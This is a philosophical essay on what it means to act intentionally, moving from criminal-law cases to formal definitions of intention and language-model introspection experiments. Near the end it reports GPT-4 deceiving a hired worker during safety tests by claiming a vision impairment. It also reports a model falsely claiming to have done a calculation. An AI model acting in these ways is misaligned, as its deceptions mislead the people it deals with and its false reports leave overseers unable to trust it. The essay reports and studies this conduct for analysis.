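Bobby's lawyer might argue that the bomb went off too accidentally for Bobby to be guilty of murder. The Code includes the test of whether a result was "too remote or accidental" among its culpability requirements. Robinson, in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, thinks this is a mistake, because the test concerns the connection between conduct and result. Either way, the satellite is no reason to doubt that Bobby intended to kill his uncle, and he could still be guilty of attempted murder.

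Suppose a man pours his uncle a drink from an unlabelled bottle, which turns out to contain poison. If he was sure it was sherry, he neither intended to poison his uncle nor poisoned him intentionally. Now suppose instead that he had heard that one of the thousand bottles in the cellar contained poison, and picked one at random in the hope of finding it. He did not know what was in the bottle in this case either. He may not have poisoned his uncle intentionally, since he succeeded by luck, but he was certainly trying to poison him.

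## Can a system that pursues goals act intentionally?

A juror can assume that the man who picked a bottle from his cellar had beliefs and aims, but it is disputed whether a thermostat, a fox, a company or a computer program has any. All four can pursue a goal, in the sense that they tend to bring about a certain result and adjust when something gets in the way. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the boiler on when the room cools and off when it warms up, but we don't normally say that it heats the room on purpose. Gibbons draws a similar line for animals, suggesting in passing that a purely biological explanation of feeding, fleeing and fighting may be enough for animals "without the conceptual resources to do these things intentionally".

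### Predicting a system by its aims

Daniel Dennett thought that we can find out whether something has beliefs by seeing how well we can predict it by assuming that it does. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three methods of prediction. The first relies on physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The second is to assume that a thing works as it was designed to, which lets someone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the "intentional stance", is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. This works on people and most other mammals, and hunters can use it to design better traps.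 It also works on a chess computer, which we can expect not to take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

For Dennett, a believer just is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this method. He considered this an objective matter because a method of prediction either works or doesn't. Astrology, for example, doesn't work on anyone. He was willing to apply the intentional stance even to clams and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough.

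Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but excludes the thermostat. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We could say that it wants food and thinks this is how to get it, but we can already explain everything it does by one stimulus and one response. A fox after a rabbit, by contrast, may chase it, wait by the burrow or dig, depending on what the fox sees and smells. These movements have nothing in common except that each is likely to get the fox food in surroundings like those, though it can be mistaken, as when the burrow is empty. Under Bennett's "unity condition", we can attribute beliefs and desires only where doing so unites behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. The fox meets this condition, but the thermostat and the sea creature do not.

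Both philosophers look only at patterns of behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also requires real internal states. List argues that predictive success is evidence that a system has beliefs and aims, but is not what having them consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. The system must have states that represent how things are and states that represent how they are to become, and these must make a difference to what it does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" controls whether he raises his arm if he would not raise it without the intention, and would still raise it with the intention in similar circumstances.

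The two views differ on systems that behave like agents but lack the right kind of internal states. Suppose a chess program looks up every move in an enormous table that a better program filled in beforehand. We can predict its moves just as well by treating it as a rational player, so it counts as a believer under Dennett's definition. List could answer that this predictive success is misleading evidence, because nothing in the program represents the loss of a rook as something to avoid. But List does not require anything mysterious or biological. He points out that we can describe a person as a mass of neurons without denying that she votes for reasons, and he thinks the same holds for a program and its circuits.

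### Four systems and four principles

Neither view is enough to establish whether a system acts intentionally, because a person with beliefs and aims can still trip unintentionally. Some accounts also require the agent to know what it is doing, while another requires control but not knowledge.

The thermostat fails the Practical Knowledge Principle and the Epistemic Condition whichever account of belief we accept. It registers the temperature of the room but not what it is doing. If the boiler has broken down, the thermostat still closes the switch as usual, and it has no internal state that distinguishes heating the room from failing to. The Knowledge Hypothesis is easier to satisfy, because a follower of Dennett might say that the thermostat knows that closing the switch warms the room. On the control view, a good thermostat would score very highly by Shepherd's measure, but he also requires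 a plan that helps to cause the behaviour, and it is doubtful that a dial set to 20 degrees counts as a plan.

A fox digging for a rabbit has control, since it can catch rabbits repeatedly in varied conditions. It also seems to know that digging is a way to reach them. To meet the Epistemic Condition, it must know that it is digging for a rabbit, and know this through knowing how to do it. That is plausible if it keeps track of its own progress. The Practical Knowledge Principle requires it to know that it is digging *intentionally*. If knowing this takes a concept of intentional action, foxes and very young children presumably never act intentionally. Beddor and Pavese dropped this requirement because of gradual changes like the one in the story of Sisyphus, but the fox is another good reason to drop it.

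Suppose a construction company is building a bridge. The directors decided to build it, the engineers know how, and the site manager knows what the crews did today, but no one person knows all of this. If only individual people can know things, the company fails all three knowledge conditions, although it has built many bridges and clearly has control. If the company can know whatever its members know in their official roles, it may meet all three. The Epistemic Condition would still require a suitable connection between these pieces of knowledge. If the directors learned from a newspaper that the bridge was going up, for example, their knowledge would not come from the company's knowledge of how to build bridges.

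Not every group that brings something about is an agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish, so that the stock collapses and the authorities ban fishing the next year. Each fisherman may have believed that the others would overfish anyway, and so bears little blame for the collapse. If we treat them all as a single agent, that agent is almost entirely to blame, because it could have fished less. But assigning blame this way doesn't show that the fleet acted. If we had treated the fleet as a rational agent that wanted to fish the next year, we would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Treating the construction company as a rational agent works much better, because it has directors who can make a decision and staff who carry it out.

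The last system is a program that steers a delivery robot. It stores a map and a destination, searches for a series of moves that leads there, and searches again if a corridor is blocked. On List's definitions, its map can be a belief and its destination a desire. If its sensors keep the map accurate, it is hard to say why the program would not know which route leads to the destination, unless knowledge requires consciousness or something else not yet mentioned. Such programs usually also track where the robot is on the route, which may count as knowing what it is doing. They do not normally represent any of this as intentional, and a programmer could not supply that knowledge just by adding the label "intentional".

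A robot could also learn its way without any map. Engineers often train programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually comes to favour whatever earns it rewards. A "model-free" program learns which move to make in each situation but does not predict where the move will lead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program rewarded for a result could be said to want that result, and training makes it choose actions that produce the result more often. But the paper concedes that calling this "belief" may stretch the word too far, since a program with no model does not know whether its action can have that result. Its behaviour may look the same as the planning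 program's on a familiar route, but the Knowledge Hypothesis gives a reason to treat the two differently.

The table shows how the verdicts change. The knowledge conditions are only necessary, so a "yes" in their columns means that the principle does not rule out intentional action.

| System | Practical Knowledge Principle | Epistemic Condition | Knowledge Hypothesis | Control without knowledge |
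|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Only on a very generous view of belief | No, unless its setting is a plan |
| Fox | No, if this takes a concept of intentional action | Yes, if it keeps track of what it is doing | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes, if its members' knowledge counts as its own | Yes, on the same assumption, if its know-how is the source | Yes, on the same assumption | Yes |
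| Planning program | No | Yes, if its record of its progress is knowledge | Yes, if its map is a belief | Yes, if its route is a plan |

### Does knowledge require concepts or self-awareness?

Gibbons's remark about animals suggests that an agent can do intentionally only what it can represent. That claim is plausible. A dog with no concept of a contract might sit on one, but not intentionally. But this gives us no reason to deny that it intentionally sits on something soft. The remark is much less plausible as a reason to deny that animals do anything intentionally, and Gibbons does not argue for that.

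Pavese's revised view requires agents to know that their means are *sufficiently likely* to work. This requirement may seem even harder for animals to meet, since foxes, for example, have no theory of probability. Pavese answers that a person can have high confidence in something without any concept of likelihood. If a fox waits longer at one burrow than at another because rabbits have come out of it more often, the fox has something like higher confidence in that burrow, and this confidence can be accurate and well founded. Pavese offers the point about confidence as a reply to Setiya and others, who objected that intellectualists about know-how make skilled people too intellectual.

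The reply removes only one of the concepts that the view seems to require. As Pavese states the view, agents must know that *they themselves* are likely to succeed by certain means, so they may still need some way of thinking about themselves, though it can be very simple. A robot's map can record every object by its distance and direction from the robot, so the robot doesn't have to appear on it. The robot then has information about what it can reach, even though it has no symbol for itself.

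Gibbons's view doesn't involve self-awareness in a stronger sense, as the ability to tell what one knows by examining one's own mind. He says that control requires awareness, but he means awareness of the car or the bomb. He argues that unconscious states count as mental because they help to explain behaviour through what they represent, and that knowledge counts as mental for the same reason. On this view, the fox can know where the rabbit is without knowing that it knows. A supporter of the Practical Knowledge Principle can't leave out self-awareness in this way, because that principle is about the agent's knowledge of its own intentional action.

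### Knowledge in a notebook

The company's plans are partly in filing cabinets, and the robot's map may be on a server in another building. Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, argue that a knowledge condition is too restrictive if the knowledge has to be inside the agent's head. They start from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Inga and Otto. Inga remembers things in the ordinary way. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers proposed that something outside the head is part of a person's mind if it does what we would readily call thinking or remembering if it happened inside the head. On this "parity principle", Otto's notebook is part of his memory.

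In Carter and Andrada's example, Inga and Otto each drive for about 50 hours from New York to Los Angeles. Inga has memorised the map, while Otto relies on his notebook to stay on the right motorway. Inga can't be thinking "I am driving to Los Angeles" for the entire journey, and Paul's example of the absent-minded driver suggests that people may not even be thinking about the step they are taking. So anyone who accepts the Practical Knowledge Principle should allow the required knowledge to be stored in memory. By the parity principle, it can then also be stored in Otto's notebook. If we insist that it must be in his head, we have to say that Inga drives to Los Angeles intentionally and Otto does not, which Carter and Andrada find hard to believe. They don't endorse either the Practical Knowledge Principle or the view that minds extend beyond heads, and argue only that people who accept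 the first have a reason to accept the second.

The argument is less effective against the Knowledge Hypothesis, because Otto presumably knows that following his notebook is a way to get to Los Angeles, even if he has no idea which motorway to take. That is knowledge of a means, and it is in his head. Many drivers following directions from their phone know no more than this about their route.

The example would be harder for a defender of the Practical Knowledge Principle if Otto forgot where he was going when he reached Missouri and had to look it up in his notebook. On the parity principle, he would be remembering. But he would also be reading to find out what he was doing, like Paul's driver when she looks at the dashboard. So even if the notebook can store knowledge, it may not be able to store practical knowledge.

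Carter and Andrada make a similar argument about know-how. Neil, whom they base on the artist Neil Harbisson, is colour-blind but has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. He decorates a museum in beautifully matched colours. Charles, who is also colour-blind, gets an equally good result by picking colours at random. Only Neil matched the colours intentionally. Carter and Andrada conclude that philosophers who regard know-how as a skill should allow the skill to depend partly on the device. One could object that Neil's skill is entirely in his brain and that the device merely supplies it with information, as a lamp does for a painter. They reply that even with the device off, Neil has something that a person who could never learn to use it would lack, and that this is easier to explain if his skill belongs to him and the device together. But what he keeps could just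 be his trained ability to interpret the sounds, which is in his head. They admit that their opponents can give a coherent account of the case.

By the parity principle, if Otto's notebook can hold his knowledge, it would be arbitrary to deny that drawings and site reports can hold a company's. But the company's staff must consult and rely on these documents as Otto relies on his notebook, so a report that nobody reads would not count.

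### Defining intention for artificial agents

Computer scientists have tried to avoid some of these disputes by defining intention mathematically. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to causal models of the world and by how much it values each outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action had no effect on that thing.

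This rough version fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he would do so to kill either of them. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rough version implies that he does not intend to kill either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of results such that, if all of them were guaranteed, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. For Louis, this set contains both deaths. If only Rufus's death mattered to him, the set would contain only that death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

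The verdicts depend on how the modeller describes the situation. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has one variable for both, the person counts as intending his death. The variables in such models have much the same role as descriptions do for Davidson.

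Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition. Their agent follows a policy, meaning a rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A "setting" fixes everything that the model leaves to chance. An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. For each variable in O, this set of settings includes e.
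2. There is an alternative policy π′, from a reference set of policies the agent could have followed, such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed). Here EU is the agent's expected utility, and "with Y fixed" means that each variable in Y has, in its own set of settings, the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller Y, and no smaller set of settings for any variable in Y, satisfies the second condition.

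The second condition is included because the agent would have no reason to prefer its policy if these outcomes were going to happen anyway. The third excludes side effects. The settings exclude results that the agent could not influence. For example, a program that recommends videos may do best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, although it can do nothing to bring this about. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition wrongly implies that the program intends this outcome.

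### Does the definition fit Bobby?

Bobby is certain that pressing the button will set off the bomb and kill his uncle. Suppose his uncle's death has a utility of 100 for him and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1. His expected utility is then 99 if he presses it and 0 if he doesn't. If we fix his uncle's death so that it happens either way, not pressing gives him 100 and pressing gives him 99, so the second condition holds. If we fix nothing, pressing is better, so no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. Bobby therefore "intentionally causes" his uncle's death. The same calculation applies to the explosion, which he intends as a means.

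The satellite doesn't affect the result, because Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model of the world, and in Bobby's model the button sets off the bomb. The result would be the same if the signal had reached the bomb directly, or if the bomb had been a dud and his uncle had lived. Despite its wording, the definition covers what Bobby intends, not whether he brings it about intentionally. Ward and colleagues themselves distinguish their notion from intentional action, and count it as an advantage that intent does not depend on success. They also prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, but only in the agent's own model.

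Requiring that the decision also cause the intended outcome is not enough to define intentional action, if Gibbons is right about Bobby. Bobby chose to press the button, he intended his uncle's death, and his uncle would not have died if he had not pressed it. Yet according to Gibbons, he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can deal with some cases in which the accident happens earlier. They say that Davidson's climber had no alternative left once his nerves took over, and so did not let go intentionally. In another of their cases, a man on his way to murder his uncle is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He would have preferred not to hit someone he took to be a stranger, so he did not intend to. Neither explanation applies to Bobby, who had an alternative and did what he preferred.

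Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition for observers who can't see an agent's model. The observer checks whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed, instead of comparing utilities. They apply this definition to programs that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

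The behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent always adapts optimally to any change in its surroundings, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. This is close to assuming that the agent knows how its surroundings work, and Bobby does not know that. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also very inclusive. If another heater is already keeping the room warm, a thermostat leaves the boiler off. The modeller can treat this as a change of policy or as the same policy applied to a different reading.

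### Other formal definitions

An older definition comes closer to requiring knowledge. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed in 1990 that an agent intends a result if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring about the result, and it did not previously intend the opposite. This excludes Davidson's carbon copier, who does not believe he will succeed, but not Bobby, whose belief is justified.

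More recent work has mostly changed what counts as intending, not what counts as succeeding intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, measures degrees of intention in agents that make a series of decisions under uncertainty. It does not model beliefs as states of mind, so it cannot distinguish an agent who knows how a plan will work from one who is merely right about it. According to the thesis, researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a commitment with a target and a condition for how long it lasts. Such a commitment can lie dormant until the situation calls for it, like an intention to write a book review one hasn't started. This definition fits future plans better than Ward and colleagues'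 does, but an agent whose commitment is dormant has not yet achieved what it intends.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues to separate deception from accidentally misleading someone. The paper judges intent by the result that explains the way an algorithm is built. This helps regulators, who can examine a design more easily than a program's goals. But a program's goals can differ from what its designers intended. The designers of the first CoinRun program wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

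A definition of intentional action would need a further condition on how the result comes about. Control is the easier condition to add because these models already contain settings. With a model of the world as it really is, one could calculate how often the agent's policy would produce the intended result, much as Shepherd does for darts.

A condition requiring knowledge of the means is harder to formulate. Requiring the agent's model to match the real one would fail for the same reason as requiring events to match a plan: Bobby's model leaves out the signal's route, so it contains no error about it. Gibbons traced the problem to Bobby's evidence, but these formal models represent only how probable an agent thinks something is, not what that opinion is based on. A knowledge condition would have to represent the agent's evidence as well.

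## Do language models know what they are doing?

Unlike a fox or a thermostat, a language model will nearly always answer Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" Language models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, are programs that write text one word or part of a word at a time. Their developers train them first to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then to respond as an assistant. That text includes many people's explanations of what they are doing and why, so a model can explain itself plausibly whether or not the explanation is true. Researchers therefore compare these explanations with the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word.

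A model might represent internally what it is doing without being able to report it, or it might report it accurately for the wrong reason. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan on "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. After writing a sentence, a model sometimes named its own temperature correctly. But it generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, and another model that read the same text did just as well. The first model was like Russell's caller, who learns from the ringing that they are making a call. For Anscombe, even a report that depended on the internal state it described would not be enough unless that state also guided the action.

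### A word put into the model's answer

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops Claude, came close to testing this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). He showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the start of their answer himself (a technique called prefilling), using a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

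Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it was processing the sentence. He obtained such patterns by recording the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. The model now accepted "bread" as intentional more often, and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many others. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and adding the bread pattern after the prefilled answer had no similar effect.

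The models' answers therefore depend partly on activations from before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" looks out of place. This is evidence that when a model correctly disowns a word, it does so partly for the right reason. But when it accepts "bread", its report is false, since Lindsey supplied the word and the added pattern did nothing to produce it. Similarly, if a man is about to wave when someone else lifts his arm, he would be wrong to say that he waved, even though he intended to. The model's report reflects a state that might normally guide its choice of word, whether or not that state did so this time. Such an odd intervention might fool a person too, so the experiment doesn't show that the model lacks practical knowledge in ordinary cases.

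G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the intention itself. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, open-ended questions such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". When they repeated the question, the model chose many different foods before its further training but mostly the same one after it. They concluded that the further-trained model settles on a topic before writing its first word. They then asked the model to answer such a question and report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. In some trials, they replaced the activations stored from the question with those from a more specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

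| Who wrote the beginning of the answer | Activations stored from the question | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Unchanged | Not prefilled |
| The model | Replaced | Prefilled, in all eight subject areas, though in some only with certain timings of the replacement |
| The researchers | Unchanged | Prefilled, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five areas tested |
| The researchers | Replaced | Not prefilled; the probability of "prefilled" was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth |

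G. and Lindsey think the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the replacement may instead change which question the model treats as the one it answered. An essay on pizza is a poor answer to "Describe haggis", whatever the model had planned. This simpler explanation doesn't cover the third row of the table, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". In that case the model seems sensitive to something more specific than the question, which could be a planned topic or just how unlikely a choice haggis is.

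Even if the model consults a plan, it compares the plan with text that already exists. The replacement changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. This fits Sarah Paul's view that agents infer what they are doing from their intentions and other information. It fits Anscombe's view less well, since she held that she could say what she was writing on the blackboard with her eyes shut.

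### Noticing a disturbance

Researchers have also disturbed a model's activations and asked whether it notices. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them and asked which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. However, the task may be easier than it sounds. A simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations found the right sentence 99.1 per cent of the time. The classifier had already reached 98.3 per cent early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time.

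A model's activations can contain information that the model cannot report. When the model does learn to report the location of a disturbance, it may only be detecting an obvious trace. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task need not show any broader access to the model's own workings. The score also depends heavily on the setup, falling to 37.7 per cent when they introduced the disturbance slightly later in processing.

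Lindsey's version was more demanding. He told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey counted only answers in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models he tested reported a thought.

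Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large models with 821 concepts. One model, Qwen, reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on where they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Injections did not generally make Qwen answer yes to simple questions whose answer was clearly no, but they sometimes did when the questions were framed like the one about injected thoughts. At one setting where Qwen had done well, it reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, but the prompt's framing may still explain some of those reports.

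Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can tell that the disturbance is internal. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two of the models that had passed a test like Lindsey's often classified these trials as injections, and they could not tell prompt changes from injections even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a possible answer. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could detect injections reliably by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, which nobody would call introspection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, although such a document had helped another model.

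*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a fair argument against the suspicion that the pattern simply puts the answer into the model's output. A pattern representing bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, so something in the model must link the two before it can answer "yes". But all these experiments are about whether a report is accurate for the right reason, and none of them is about an action. A model could notice an internal state without knowing what it is doing, just as a person could notice a twinge in their arm without knowing that they are painting a wall.

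### Describing trained-in behaviour

An experiment from October 2026 bears more directly on Anscombe's requirement that the report come from the state that guides the action. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. When choosing a washing machine for "Gregor Samsa", for example, it had to apply particular weights to noise, price and three other features. The weights were random, so the model couldn't infer them from common sense, and the training examples showed only which machine to choose. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature.

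After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices fitted the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. At the earlier stage, the model resembled Kearl's cyclist Billy, who turns his bicycle expertly but gives a false account of how he does it.

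Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported its weights accurately. They measured how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, than in the others, with 0.08. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance on the other task this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the same amount.

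This is good evidence that choices and accurate reports can have a common source. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't establish whether a particular model's report shares a source with its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which is right about itself by some other means. The reports also describe standing preferences, and the model gives them in conversations where it isn't making any choice. They therefore show at most that it knows how it tends to choose, not that it knows what it is doing.

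Lindsey describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had told them they were. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that adding a single pattern to a model's activations could reproduce nearly all the effects of such training, and that the model represented its behaviour separately for each task. This looks more like several narrow links between behaviour and self-description than a general ability for introspection.

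Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour when they haven't been specially trained to behave that way. They ran nine sets of tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, on twelve models or versions of models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The correlation between a model's predictions about itself and its behaviour was 0.04 when the model was given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it was shown the exact test questions. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the model's behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about *themselves* matched it better (0.35). The models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

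These models' accurate predictions seem to come from general information about AI systems, much as the reports of temperature came from the text. But predicting what one would do differs from knowing what one is doing. A person may be badly wrong about how often they give in to pressure and still know, each time, that they are giving in.

### A false account of a real calculation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the approximate size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they produce 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way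 of adding.

The model's explanation is wrong about its method but right that it was adding 36 and 59, so the mistake does not show that the model doesn't know what it is doing. People also misreport how and why they do things, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that they often make up explanations without realising it. Someone who buys a coat because a salesman flattered them may sincerely say that they liked the colour, but they still know that they are buying a coat. Giving a false answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" is different from saying "I didn't know I was doing that".

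In a more worrying example from Anthropic, a model asked for the cosine of a large number sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. That claim is about what the model did, not how it did it. A person who sincerely claimed to have done a calculation they had not done would not know what they had been doing.

The best evidence that a representation guides what a model writes comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and had it write the next line. Before it began, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added one for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".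 The representation works like Anscombe's shopping list, since changing it changes what the model produces. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and say that their methods give satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts.

The researchers did not ask the model what it was going to write. A direct test of Anscombe's requirement would add a self-report to this experiment. Researchers could replace the planned word "rabbit" with "green" and ask the model, before it writes the line, which word the line will end with. If the answer changed along with the line, the report and the writing would depend on the same state, and the model could not have found the answer by reading its own text.

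### Do they have intentions at all?

Many philosophers would say that a representation of "rabbit" is not yet an intention to write it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that playing a causal role in what happens is not enough to make an agent responsible. Reasons and commitments must also structure the agent's actions, and the agent must be able to attribute those actions to itself. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and a random procedure usually picks one. This randomness could make it hard to see what the model has chosen, but in the poetry experiment the researchers always took the most probable word, and the planned ending shaped the words before it. The requirement about commitments is harder to answer, since the model has not undertaken to stand by its plan for the end of a line.

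Another argument for refusing is that a model is only a simulator. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, and Murray Shanahan have argued that a language model can play any character in the text it learned from, and has no identity of its own. On this view, "I meant to say that" is just a line in the assistant's part, and an actor who plays Hamlet doesn't intend to kill anyone. But the actor does intend to speak the lines, so the comparison leaves open whether something intends the model's words. G. and Lindsey also think that further training changes a model's relation to its character. In their experiments, the trained models were three to four times less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing other text, and the effect was strongest when they were playing the default assistant. But they admit that a model may recognise its own text by its style, which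 does not require an intention.

Philosophers who ascribe intentions to language models can appeal to what goes on inside them. Emily Bender and colleagues object that models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without intending anything by them. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) replies that, unlike a parrot, a model has rich, structured internal states that cause what it writes. In one sense, a model intends what a sentence means if these states represent that meaning. In another sense, it has an intention if it plans what to achieve by writing the sentence.

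*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example of the second kind of intention, which it calls only "analogous" to a communicative one. During safety tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had supplied the overall goal, but the plan to deceive the worker emerged along the way. We ascribe intentions to people on similar evidence, but with GPT-4 we would also want to know whether the written reasoning shaped the reply, because the false account of addition shows that a model's explanation can misdescribe how it reached its answer.

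The fact that models write meaningful sentences does not settle the dispute. As *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains, many philosophers follow Paul Grice in basing meaning on what speakers intend their audience to think. But Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should judge whether models use words meaningfully by theories of linguistic content, not mental content. One such theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains the meaning of words by their functions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if Grindrod is right, it does not follow that models use words intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that they are genuine agents.

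It is also hard in practice to tell what a language model believes or intends. We can usually work out what an animal believes because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody knows which drives, if any, a language model has. When a person says one thing and does another, the action is often better evidence of what they believe, but a model that only converses can only produce more text. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far their formal definition of intention applies to language models, because it assumes a system that uses a causal model of its surroundings. The difficulty is smaller for a model that can hire a worker or run a program, since an observer can change its circumstances and see whether it finds another way to the same result.
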